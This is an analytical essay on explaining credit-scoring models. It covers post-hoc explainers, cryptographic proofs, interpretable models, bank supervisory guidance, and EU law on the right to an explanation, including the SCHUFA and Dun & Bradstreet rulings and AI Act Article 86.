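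A regulator could stop lenders from choosing whichever explanation method makes them look best by requiring a reasonable method in advance. Although Bordt and colleagues would object that there is no objective reason to prefer one method to another, the required method doesn't have to be uniquely correct for this to work. But the lender would still choose the model, and equally accurate models can have different explanations.

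A fixed method can also be uninformative even when everyone is honest. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it narrows down what the model could predict for other cases more than the prediction alone does. They prove that SHAP values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, and gradients are uninformative for smooth functions of unlimited complexity. Both become informative if the models are simple enough.

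Suppose the lender used a different model in which the applicant's score rises by 0.02 per £1,000 at their current income. The applicant cannot use this slope to predict the effect of a £5,000 raise if the slope could change abruptly just above that income. But if the slope can change by at most 0.002 for each extra £1,000, the raise must add between 0.075 and 0.125 to the score. Günther and colleagues suggest giving recipients this kind of additional information about the model. The applicant would still need a reason to believe the lender's figure, such as an auditor's confirmation.

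Huang and Grote propose letting people ask a limited number of "what if" questions, which don't depend on an explainer. The refused applicant would need only three, one for each fault, to show that the letter about card use was misleading. But with 30 yes-or-no features, there are 30 single changes and 435 pairs of changes to try. The applicant also has to find the error, whereas Huang and Grote think a model's developers and users should show that it is reliable in general.

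### Cryptographic proofs

A lender could instead prove that it ran the explainer correctly without revealing its model. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) does this for LIME with two cryptographic tools. The first is a commitment, a string the lender publishes that fixes the model's weights without disclosing them, so the lender can't substitute others later. The second is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows the customer that a calculation used the committed weights without revealing anything else about them.

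For each application, the lender sends the prediction, the explanation and a proof, which the customer's software checks. Because LIME depends on random variations of the case, the lender and the customer each contribute a random number, so neither can steer the result alone. Repeating LIME's whole regression inside the proof would be slow, so the lender only proves that its solution is very close to the best one.

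Yadav and colleagues tested the system on income and credit data with 14 to 23 features. For small neural networks with two layers of 16 units, a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes to produce and 0.12 seconds to check, and its size was at most 13 kilobytes. A variant that first looks for a nearby case with the opposite decision and explains the model there took almost five minutes. The researchers also tested random forests, but with only five or six trees each.

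The proof guarantees only that the lender followed the procedure, which can still produce errors. For example, the local surrogate fitted earlier gives the applicant a score of 0.663 after paying down the credit card, enough for approval, but the real model gives 0.64, which is too low. The lender could still provide a valid proof for that surrogate. Yadav and colleagues also acknowledge that their system can't detect a model that was built to have harmless explanations. They suggest addressing this with separate cryptographic proofs of how the model was trained.

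*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) considers full cryptographic proofs infeasible for machine-learning models for now, because they add computationally heavy cryptographic operations to every elementary step of the calculation. *Beyond Training* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the largest AI models and finds that none of the four vendors it examined offered such proofs as a product.

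Credit models are much smaller. A lender can also use these methods to prove facts about its decisions, which is closer to what Bordt and colleagues recommend. In *ZK-SR117*, Uddin, Orpita and colleagues (2026) divided 32,768 US mortgage applications from 2022 into 32 batches, with one proof each. Proving the difference in the model's approval rates between groups took under 4 seconds per batch, and proving its calibration error took about 15 seconds. The proved difference was within 0.0029 of the true value in the full test set. But the proof software, which ExpProof also uses, can't yet properly represent gradient-boosted trees, so these models, which are common in finance, would need custom work.

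A separate commitment to the model's weights and a proof that a public source of randomness selected the sample are both important safeguards, but they have only been designed, not built. The second would stop a bank from picking favourable cases. The data can also be wrong. During the experiments, a special code recorded in place of an ordinary number distorted the fairness figure. It also made a proof fail, which led the researchers to find it and publish a rule for cleaning the data. A wrong value that didn't disrupt the proof could easily have gone unnoticed.

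Uddin and colleagues compare their approach with secure hardware, in which a protected part of a processor runs the calculation and certifies which program it ran. Secure hardware is faster and easier to deploy, but the examiner has to trust the manufacturer, and researchers have broken the protection of such processors.

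## Whether high-stakes decisions should use only interpretable models

Audits, fixed explainers and cryptographic proofs are all attempts to compensate for a model that nobody can interpret. The lender could avoid part of the problem by using an interpretable model.

### Rudin's argument

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that explaining opaque models instead of building interpretable ones is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could do catastrophic harm to society.

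The argument for using only interpretable models in high-stakes decisions has four premises. Post-hoc explanations only approximate the model, so some will be false. A false explanation can do serious harm when a decision affects someone's liberty, health or finances. An interpretable model is its own explanation, so that explanation can't be false. And interpretable models are often as accurate as opaque ones. If these premises are true, an opaque model adds risk without any benefit, and high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models.

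Only some post-hoc explanations are approximate. Surrogates and attributions estimated from samples are approximate, but a counterfactual such as "without the missed payment, you would have scored 0.76" is exactly true of the lender's model.

The claim that an interpretable model can't be misdescribed by its own formula is much stronger, as the global surrogate from the loan example shows. As an explanation of the lender's model, the surrogate wrongly implied that paying down the credit card would win the loan. But suppose the lender scraps its model and uses the surrogate to make decisions. The applicant now scores 0.55 and is still refused, but paying down the card would raise the score to 0.69, and the lender would approve the loan. The advice is now true because the letter contains the formula the lender uses to decide.

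### What an additive model's explanation looks like

The explainable boosting machine is a common interpretable model for tables of data. It has the form

$$g(p)=\beta_0+\sum_i f_i(x_i)+\sum_{i,j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

Here p is the predicted probability, β₀ is a starting value, each f_i is a curve for one feature, and the last sum covers a few chosen pairs of features. For yes-or-no outcomes, g(p) is usually the logarithm of the odds, which keeps the probability between 0 and 1. The software adds up many small decision trees, as in ordinary gradient boosting, but each tree may use only one feature or one chosen pair. The trees that use only income, for example, therefore add up to a single curve.

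The invented lender's original formula already has this form, if we leave out the logarithm. Its features have only two values, so each curve shrinks to two points. The refused applicant's explanation is a short sum:

| Term | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Starting value | 0.90 |
| Missed payment | −0.06 |
| High card use | −0.14 |
| Low income together with a missed payment | −0.20 |
| **Score** | **0.50** |

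This list shows the 0.20 as a single amount, whereas Shapley values had to split it between two features. The applicant can therefore see that removing either low income or the missed payment would recover all of it.

With real incomes, the lender could print the whole income curve. An applicant who earns £40,000 could then read off the effect of a £5,000 raise, which attributions can't reveal in general. The lender could also spot a dip in the curve before refusing anyone, but only if somebody looked. The model that would have approved a German applicant for asking for more money was a single decision tree, which people can read.

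An additive model's curves can show exactly how it reaches a prediction, but another model may reach the same prediction for different reasons. If low income and missed payments usually occur together, one additive model may give most of the weight to income and an equally accurate one may give it to the payments. The simple scoring models in the Catalan prison study had this problem, with nearly equal accuracy but widely varying coefficients.

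*A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* (2021) lists other interpretable models for lending, including decision trees with as few branches as possible and gradient boosting constrained so that the score can move in only one direction as a feature rises. Calling the boosted model interpretable seems generous, because a sum of 400 constrained trees is about as hard to read as a sum of 400 unconstrained ones.

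### Whether interpretable models are as accurate

Developers of credit models used to assume that a more accurate model had to be harder to understand. According to the same fair-lending paper, newer interpretable models appear to avoid this trade-off, and some leading scholars think opaque models are probably no more accurate on the tabular data that lenders mostly use. *Interpretable (not just posthoc-explainable) medical claims modeling for discharge placement* (2024), which presents an interpretable model, calls the superiority of opaque models a myth.

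Others disagree. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* (2021) argues that interpretable models can't adequately represent many interesting real-world problems. Bank regulators are divided too. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite two reports from 2023. One, by the European Banking Authority, describes a trade-off between performance and explainability. The other, by Canada's banking supervisor and the Global Risk Institute, questions whether complex models always predict better.

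Most of these are general judgements, but the Catalan prison study compares the two kinds of model directly. On the 2019 releases, the simple scoring model was 64.6% accurate, a percentage point higher than CatBoost, so using the readable model did not reduce accuracy, although neither model performed well. The heart-attack study described earlier also attributes reported accuracy to features that reveal the outcome, rather than to the type of model.

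Two datasets, on health and prisons, can't settle the question for lending. Since Rudin wrote, the alternatives to interpretable models have also grown to include tabular foundation models, neural networks trained in advance on many different tables. Older comparisons with boosted trees don't cover them.

Small test sets make it easy to conclude that two models are equally good. Suppose an additive model and a boosted one disagree about 10% of applicants. In each of those cases exactly one of them is right, so the gap in accuracy depends only on how the disagreements fall. With n test cases, its standard error is about

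$$\sqrt{0.10/n}$$

or one percentage point for 1,000 cases. A real gap of one point would be indistinguishable from chance. The whole German Credit dataset is no larger than that, so a finding of "no significant difference" there means little. A lender with 100,000 past loans could measure the gap to within about a tenth of a point, and for a lender that size one point is 1,000 decisions. Lenders are therefore in a much better position than researchers to test the premise, and they can test it on the customers they actually have.

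They would also need the right measure, because a simpler model can make more correct decisions and still cost the lender more. If the invented lender replaces its model with the surrogate, one decision in eight changes: applicants with a low income and a missed payment, but no high card use, now get the loan. If the old model's scores were correct and all profiles are equally common, 64% of the newly approved group repay, and the share of right decisions rises from 71.5% to 75%. Yet the lender is slightly worse off. Its threshold of 65% implies that a default costs as much as turning away about 1.86 good customers. Refusing 100 such applicants turns away 64 good customers, while approving them leads to 36 defaults, which cost as much as turning away 67.

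If an opaque model is better than an interpretable one, choosing between them becomes a moral question. The genomics paper cites an argument by Watson and colleagues that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best health outcomes on average, even if it is opaque. This is persuasive when someone has measured outcomes in actual use, but much less so when the evidence is accuracy on held-out data, because a model can score well on that data by relying on a hospital tag in the corner of an X-ray.

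Readable models may also help less than Rudin's argument suggests. In the apartment-price experiments, people who could see a model's formula were worse at correcting one of its obvious mistakes. And a lender can keep even the simplest formula secret. The clearest benefit is to outsiders who do get access, because they can check the formula line by line and the lender has much less room to pick a convenient explanation.

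### Long formulas, images and text

An additive model with 30 features has 30 curves, and up to 435 pair terms if the software may use every pair. Reading all 465 at one minute each would take almost eight hours. A letter could list only the largest contributions for one applicant, but if hundreds of small terms decide the case, the list leaves out most of the reasons, and the lender is again choosing how to summarise the model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that supervisors may struggle to understand even inherently interpretable models.

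Additive models are even harder to apply to images. A small greyscale X-ray of 200 by 200 pixels has 40,000 features, so an additive model would need 40,000 curves and could have about 800 million pair terms. The curves would also mean very little, because the same fracture can appear anywhere in the picture and the brightness of one pixel is almost no guide to a patient's condition. Rudin nevertheless includes computer vision among the fields in which interpretable models could replace opaque ones. These models would have to work with units larger than pixels, such as recognisable parts of the image.

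In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) accepts Rudin's criticism of explainers but thinks it is too late in many fields to use only interpretable models for text. Public bodies, hospitals and lawyers already use language models, and a decision tree can't do the same work.

Leonelli proposes a compromise for cases such as welfare claims. Experts first build a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by explicit probabilities. The variables might include employment status, income, residency and contribution record. A language model reads the claimant's documents and suggests a value for each variable. The network checks whether the values fit together, sends inconsistent ones back to the language model, and calculates the result. A language model then puts the result into words.

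This would make the decision rule readable, but the language model's reading of the documents would remain opaque. If it misread a payslip, the result could be wrong even if every later step were faithful. Leonelli calls the translation from text to variables the most uncertain part of the design, and the problem remains unsolved. But claimants would have a list of extracted facts to check, and errors of fact are among the strongest grounds for reversing a decision.

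It also seems that organisations can still choose an interpretable model for some tasks. A lender may have to use a language model to read a letter from an employer, but if it already has income, payments and card use in a table, it can still score them with a formula.

### How simple an accurate explanation can be

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) proves a formal version of the idea that explanations only approximate the models they explain. It treats an explanation as a simpler model, g, that stands in for the original model, f. It measures a model's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces the same outputs. If K(g) is smaller than K(f) by more than a fixed constant, then g and f give different outputs for at least one input.

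If g matched f on every input, the short program for g would also be a program for f. Then f would have a program shorter than its own shortest program, which is impossible.

The theorem is correct, but it guarantees only one mismatch, which could be on one input in a billion. It also defines complexity as the length of the shortest program that computes the same function as the model, not as the model's size. A network with a million weights may compute something simple, and no general method can determine whether it does, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable.

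Rao also makes the much stronger claim that any explanation noticeably shorter than a random yes-or-no function, which has no pattern to exploit, is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. This is false, because an explanation could list the correct answers for three quarters of the inputs and answer "no" to the rest. It would be about a quarter shorter than the full list and wrong on only about an eighth of the inputs. Rao's calculation works only for explanations less than about 18% as long as the function.

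A useful quantity for rule-makers is κ(δ), the length of the shortest explanation whose error is at most δ. If a law demands an explanation shorter than k with an error of at most δ, nobody can obey it using a model whose κ(δ) is greater than k. Rao concludes that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error, and suggests that some current proposals implicitly set requirements that cannot be met.

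That conclusion depends on treating an explanation as a replacement for the whole model. A law may ask for much less:

- **A true statement about one case.** The applicant's counterfactuals are short and exact, and they don't claim to reproduce the model elsewhere.
- **An account of the decisions only.** Two questions, about missed payments and income, reproduce all eight of the lender's decisions, though they can't reproduce its scores.
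- **An account of nearby cases.** Rao points out that local explanations can be far simpler than global ones. If a model changes smoothly, a single number describes it well within a small enough neighbourhood. But a neighbourhood that small may contain no other customers.

A law can also restrict the models themselves, as Rudin proposes. Rao's theorem doesn't show that this would make predictions worse. A simpler model's predictions must sometimes differ from the complex model's, but the complex model may be wrong in those cases. Some of its complexity may come from fitting random errors in the training data, and a simpler model that doesn't fit those errors could predict repayment just as well or better.

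### What a paper for bank supervisors would allow

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues take a middle position in a September 2025 paper from the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the Bank for International Settlements that works with financial supervisors. The paper gives its authors' views, not official policy. It lists five mostly familiar weaknesses of explainers: their explanations can be unfaithful to the model, they can be unstable, they may not hold for a wider population, they have no accepted measure of correctness, and they can look plausible but mislead.

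Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think supervisors could require either inherently interpretable models or sufficiently informative explainers for critical decisions. A bank might need several explainers for a complex model. They also suggest that supervisors set stricter standards for riskier uses and require developers to justify a complex model by showing how much better it performs than simpler models in a variety of scenarios.

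Up to this point Rudin could largely agree, at least about choosing the simpler of two equally good models. The difference comes when the complex model wins. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would let supervisors waive part of the explainability standard if its performance is "unambiguously and significantly better". The shortfall in explainability would have to be limited, and supervisors would take into account how risky the use is. Banks would also need safeguards:

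- frequent tests of whether outputs stay stable and repeatable, including tests by third parties
- continuous monitoring of outputs
- stronger data governance and human oversight
- automatic "circuit breakers" that stop the model in extreme or unexpected situations
- readiness to withdraw the model quickly if its performance proves faulty, where the stakes for customers or the bank are high

Most of these measures would limit the damage from a bad model without showing why it made a decision. A model can consistently refuse the same applicant for a bad reason, and stability tests wouldn't reveal that reason. Human oversight is an especially doubtful substitute, since people in the experiments described earlier often failed to catch a model's mistakes even when they were given an explanation. Monitoring repayment is more promising, but it covers only the loans the bank granted.

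Banks must hold capital against possible losses, and some are allowed to estimate those losses with their own models. The paper treats these models separately. The Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, for example, has used machine learning to estimate losses for credit risk. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest allowing complex models only for certain risks, or setting a stricter output floor, a minimum based on the standard calculation. The floor limits how far a mistaken model can reduce the bank's required capital, even if nobody understands the mistake. Suppose the standard method requires £100 million and a bank's model only £60 million. With a floor of 70% the bank must hold £70 million, and with a floor of 85% it must hold £85 million.

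Some supervisors are stricter. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates tells banks not to treat a third-party model as fit for purpose if they don't fully understand it. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors suggests considering simpler models where the risks are high or the explainers have limitations. As another option, it suggests using complex models only to challenge and fine-tune traditional ones.

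### The US guidance in force

SR 11-7, issued in 2011, was the main US guidance on banks' models for 15 years. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues discuss it, but it no longer applies. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced it with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve numbers SR 26-2.

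The new guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers statistical models and most machine learning, including gradient-boosted credit models, but excludes generative AI and AI agents. It mentions interpretability once, where it says that "interpretability measures" or a comparison with other models may be a more practical way to check whether a model's design is sound than an evaluation of the underlying theory. A bank could use such a comparison to check whether an additive model would do as well as its boosted trees, but the guidance doesn't tell it to.

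The guidance also doesn't require an interpretable model or an explainer. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They may still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

The change also removed a more specific instruction. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the OCC's 2021 handbook called for judging whether a hard-to-evaluate model was explainable enough for its particular use. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the new guidance, withdrew that handbook and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring. It also announced that the regulators would soon request information on banks' use of AI. A later OCC report, quoted in Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), still lists "lack of explainability" among the challenges of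 more advanced AI.

In November 2026, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework for "Super Intelligence", its new term for AI. The framework mainly covers generative AI and agents, and other models remain under the April guidance. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists explainability among the factors a bank may consider when it rates the risk of a use. The framework creates no new requirements for banks and leaves their existing legal obligations unchanged, including the notices they owe to borrowers. In it, the OCC acknowledges that opaque systems may make outcomes harder to explain.

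## The right to an explanation in European Union law

In the European Union, a refused loan applicant's right to an explanation comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the data-protection law that has applied since May 2018. Bank supervisors' guidance on models doesn't give applicants this right. The AI Act adds another right to an explanation, and two recent directives cover consumer loans and platform work such as food delivery. Which of these laws helps an applicant depends largely on how much a human was involved in the refusal.

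### The GDPR's wording and the old dispute

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

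Article 15 gives people access to the data an organisation holds about them. Under Article 15(1)(h), they can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such automated decisions and about their likely consequences. Articles 13 and 14 require organisations to provide the same information without being asked, usually when they collect the data.

None of these articles contains the word "explanation". It appears only in Recital 71, part of the regulation's introduction, which lists a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" among the safeguards people should have. Recitals help courts interpret a law, but they aren't binding.

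In 2017, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR therefore gave people no right to have an individual decision explained. Legislators had considered putting the right into a binding article but left it in the recital. Articles 13 and 14 use the same phrase as Article 15 about the logic involved, and organisations often have to give that information before any decision exists, when they can describe only the system in general. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their rights, and that someone who asks under Article 15 may already have had a decision made against them.

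The invented lender could satisfy the first view by sending every customer a leaflet stating that its model considers income, missed payments and card use, but under the second it would have to tell the refused applicant why the score was 0.50. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, reported shortly before the AI Act's adoption that opinion had shifted towards the second view. It cited Advocate General Pikamäe, an adviser to the EU's highest court, who thought that Article 15 covered the reasons for a particular result as well as the method. The court has since decided two cases about this, both involving credit scores.

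### SCHUFA: when a score is itself a decision

Many lenders buy scores from an agency. The agency can then claim that it decides nothing, while the lender can claim that it doesn't know how the agency computed the score. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with this problem in December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen*, better known by the name of the agency, SCHUFA.

A German lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held and demanded that it erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method. Citing trade secrecy, it refused to say which factors it had used or how it weighted them, and added that its business partners made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse took no action against the agency. OQ sued, and a court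 in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision.

Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it is solely automated, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The CJEU found that all three conditions were met. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and the term is broad enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically. The effects were significant because, as the Wiesbaden court had found, a bank almost always refuses the loan when the score is too low. Producing a score is therefore a decision in its own right if the lender "draws strongly" on the score.

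The judges also considered what would follow if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. SCHUFA would owe OQ no information about its logic, because it would have made no automated decision. The bank might owe her that information but generally wouldn't have it. Two companies could therefore avoid the duty to provide it by dividing the work between them.

The CJEU also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it, so an agency whose scores are decisive needs one of the three permitted grounds to produce them. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that German law provided one, because the relevant provision regulates how companies use scores rather than how agencies produce them.

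It is less clear how strongly a lender must rely on a score for Article 22 to apply, because "almost all cases" describes the facts of this case and isn't a threshold. The ruling also doesn't directly cover a lender that uses its own model and has a loan officer approve each result. The argument about divided information is weaker there, because one company has all the information. But if any human signature were enough to take a decision outside Article 22, lenders could easily avoid the rule. The trusting officer in the earlier example, who follows 90% of the model's recommendations, may add little to the decision. The CJEU's concern with actual influence suggests that such an officer's signature shouldn't be enough, although the court didn't decide that question here.

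### Dun & Bradstreet: what the explanation must contain

In the case behind the second judgment, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused an Austrian customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. Dun & Bradstreet challenged the order in court, arguing that a trade secret protected everything it hadn't already told her.

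The agency had told her very little. It said it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and the information it sent suggested that her credit standing was very good, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal. In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this information was insufficient. The decision became final, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the agency had already complied, even though the agency had provided nothing new.

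CK then asked Vienna's administrative court to enforce the ruling. To find out what exactly the agency had to hand over, that court appointed an expert, whose minimum list was long:

- the personal data that went into each factor
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value CK received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

So that CK could check all this, the expert also wanted the agency to provide a list of scores it had computed with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

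The CJEU interpreted "meaningful information" from its wording, context and purpose. In some languages the phrase stresses that the information is useful, in others that it is important, and in English and German it can also mean that the information is easy to understand. The court treated these meanings as complementary. The context includes Article 12, which requires information to be concise, transparent and intelligible. The purpose was the most important factor. The information is meant to let people give their point of view and contest the decision, which they can't do effectively unless they understand the reasons for it.

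Article 15(1)(h) therefore gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result in their case. This settles the dispute in favour of the second view. The reasoning relied partly on Recital 71.

The explanation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data the system used and how. Sending a complex formula or describing every step isn't enough, because people couldn't easily understand either one. The owner of a complex system must still explain it. The invented lender's formula may be short enough to send with a brief comment, but a gradient-boosted model isn't.

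The CJEU also suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is essentially a counterfactual, such as telling the refused applicant that they would have scored 0.76 without the missed payment. But the CJEU made this suggestion for profiling like that in CK's case and left the assessment to the Vienna court, so lenders can't assume that any true counterfactual will be enough.

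The words "actually applied" in effect require the explanation to be faithful, so a plausible account of a calculation that never took place isn't enough. If the real profile differed from the one Dun & Bradstreet had described, the company had to explain the difference.

But the right to a faithful explanation doesn't include everything needed to check that explanation. The Vienna court had asked whether the information must be extensive enough for the person to check its accuracy. The CJEU did not require this, nor did it adopt the expert's list of comparison scores. The general right of access lets people check their own data, which would help the applicant whose file shows a namesake's missed payment, but it doesn't let them check whether the lender's surrogate matches its model.

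### Who may see the trade secrets

Secrecy may limit an explanation, but it doesn't justify refusing all information. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, the CJEU requires it to give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or the court. That body weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret, but the CJEU ruled that a country can't decide the outcome in advance like this.

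This procedure gives an authority the access that outside auditors usually lack. Under the GDPR, the authority can demand all the information it needs for its work, and its staff are bound to secrecy. It could run the lender's model, compare the results with the letter, and tell the applicant whether they match without publishing the formula.

However, going to court can be slow. More than five years passed between the Austrian court's decision in CK's favour and the CJEU's judgment, and the case then had to go back to the court in Vienna. Few people would go through that for a phone contract, and someone who needs a loan can't wait that long.

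Regulators can act faster. In 2023, Berlin's data protection commissioner fined a bank €300,000 after its system automatically rejected a credit card application from a customer with a good credit score and a regular high income. When the customer asked why, the bank gave only general information about its scoring method. In a similar case in 2025, Hamburg's commissioner fined a financial company €492,000 after it automatically rejected card applications from several customers with good credit and then failed to give them adequate reasons.

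### A proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a wider package, the Digital Omnibus. Article 22, which now begins with a right not to be subject to automated decisions, would instead list the conditions under which organisations may make them. The three grounds would remain, but an organisation could rely on a contract even if a human could have made the same decision. Customers could no longer argue, as they can today, that a lender doesn't need full automation because its staff could assess the application.

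The proposal keeps the right to contest a decision and the wording that the CJEU interpreted in CK's case. But it would make it easier to refuse access requests from people who abuse the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. A lender might argue that an applicant who mainly wants the loan is abusing the right in this way. That argument ought to fail, since the CJEU regards contesting the decision as the main purpose of the explanation.

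The Commission split its package, and legislators have so far adopted only the part on AI. The German IT security consultancy usd reported in its article *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the other parts were still under negotiation and that agreement was expected in the first half of 2027.

### What the AI Act asks of the system

The GDPR regulates what organisations do with personal data. The AI Act regulates AI systems, and its strictest rules are for "high-risk" uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives credit scoring and software that sorts job applications as examples. The Commission justifies the rules partly by saying that it is hard to find out why a system made a decision, and therefore hard to tell whether someone has been treated unfairly.

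The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. A bank that buys a scoring model is a deployer, and one that builds its own is both. Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, the provider must design a high-risk system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately. It must also supply instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". They have to include:

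- what the system is for, how accurate it is and what may reduce its accuracy
- where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people
- where applicable, what it can do to help explain its output
- the measures for human oversight, including technical ones that help deployers interpret the output

A loan officer could learn things from these instructions that an explanation of a single refusal can't show. For example, figures for particular groups might show that the model underestimates applicants with a low income and a missed payment, but only if the provider measured that group. The phrase "where applicable" is a significant weakness, because it leaves unclear whether a provider must include an explainer. Article 13 also sets no minimum for how faithful an explainer must be. A system might also qualify because its model is simple enough to interpret directly.

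Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

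People in the experiments described earlier often followed wrong advice, so oversight could be ineffective even if a provider supplied every tool that Article 14 mentions. To find out whether oversight works, the lender would have to measure how often its officers correct the model's mistakes.

### Article 86 and the GDPR compared

Articles 13 and 14 mainly benefit the people who use a system. Article 86 gives the people affected by a system the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer. This right covers the systems in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, except those for critical infrastructure such as power and water supply.

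| | GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, including a score on which someone else draws strongly | A decision based on the output of a high-risk system in Annex III, with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights |
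| **Who must explain** | The organisation that controls the data processing, which may be a credit agency | The deployer that made the decision |
| **Content** | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data to reach the result | The role of the AI system in the procedure, and the main elements of the decision |
| **Exceptions** | Trade secrets and the rights of others, weighed case by case, and restrictions in EU or national law | Exceptions in EU or national law, and any case in which other EU law already provides the right |

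The most important difference is that Article 86 also covers decisions that are not fully automated. If a loan officer refuses the applicant after seeing the score of 0.50, the refusal is still based on the system's output, however carefully the officer considered it. The explanation must also cover the main elements of the whole decision. If the officer was actually concerned about a gap in the applicant's employment, the letter should include that, although no attribution computed from the model could reveal it.

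In other respects the GDPR is broader. It covers automated rules written by hand, whereas the AI Act covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs. The GDPR also applies to the credit agency, while Article 86 of the AI Act puts the duty on the deployer that makes the decision. The deployer is often the party that knows least about the model, a problem the CJEU had to solve in SCHUFA. The instructions required by Article 13 are supposed to give deployers what they need, but a bank whose supplier included no way of explaining outputs would struggle to say more than that the score was low.

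Under the last exception in the table, Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law doesn't already give the person this right. If the invented lender refuses an applicant without human involvement, the GDPR applies and Article 86 adds little. Article 86 matters most for decisions that people make with a system's help, for example in recruitment, education and public benefits.

### Whether Article 86 has any effect yet

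In July 2026, shortly before most of the AI Act was due to apply, the European Parliament and Council postponed its main rules for high-risk systems. Their *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) entered into force on 27 July and produced the following timetable.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Act in general, including Article 86 |
| 2 December 2027 | Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, for systems in Annex III. This includes Articles 13, 14 and 26 |
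| 2 August 2028 | The same sections for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the regulation didn't postpone. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte notes in *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) that the general application date of 2 August 2026 hasn't changed, and the *Article 86* page of the unofficial edition of the Act at artificialintelligenceact.eu gives that date for the right to an explanation. However, two other provisions make it doubtful that an applicant can use the right yet.

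Article 6(2), which classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk, is in Chapter III, Section 1, so it doesn't apply until December 2027. A lender could reasonably argue that no system is legally high-risk before then, so Article 86 has nothing to apply to. An applicant could reasonably reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that legislators chose to postpone three sections but not this right. The legislators' stated reasons for the delay were missing standards, guidance and national authorities, and a lender hardly needs a technical standard to state the main elements of a refusal.

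The other provision, Article 111(2), is much harder for the applicant to answer. As amended, it exempts "operators" of high-risk systems that were on the market or in use before Chapter III's date of application, 2 December 2027, unless the system's design changes significantly from that date on. Operators, as the Act defines them, include deployers. Any system that a lender uses today came into use before that date and can't yet have changed after it. So even if the system already counts as high-risk, its deployer doesn't yet owe anyone an explanation under Article 86.

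Article 86 is best read as having formally applied since August 2026 but giving people no usable right before December 2027, because the article that sets the grace period exempts operators from the whole regulation except its prohibitions. One could object that the grace period was meant for something else. The European Parliament and Council explain it in a recital as a way to give providers more time and to spare existing systems new certification, which has little to do with a customer's request for reasons. But a recital can't override an article.

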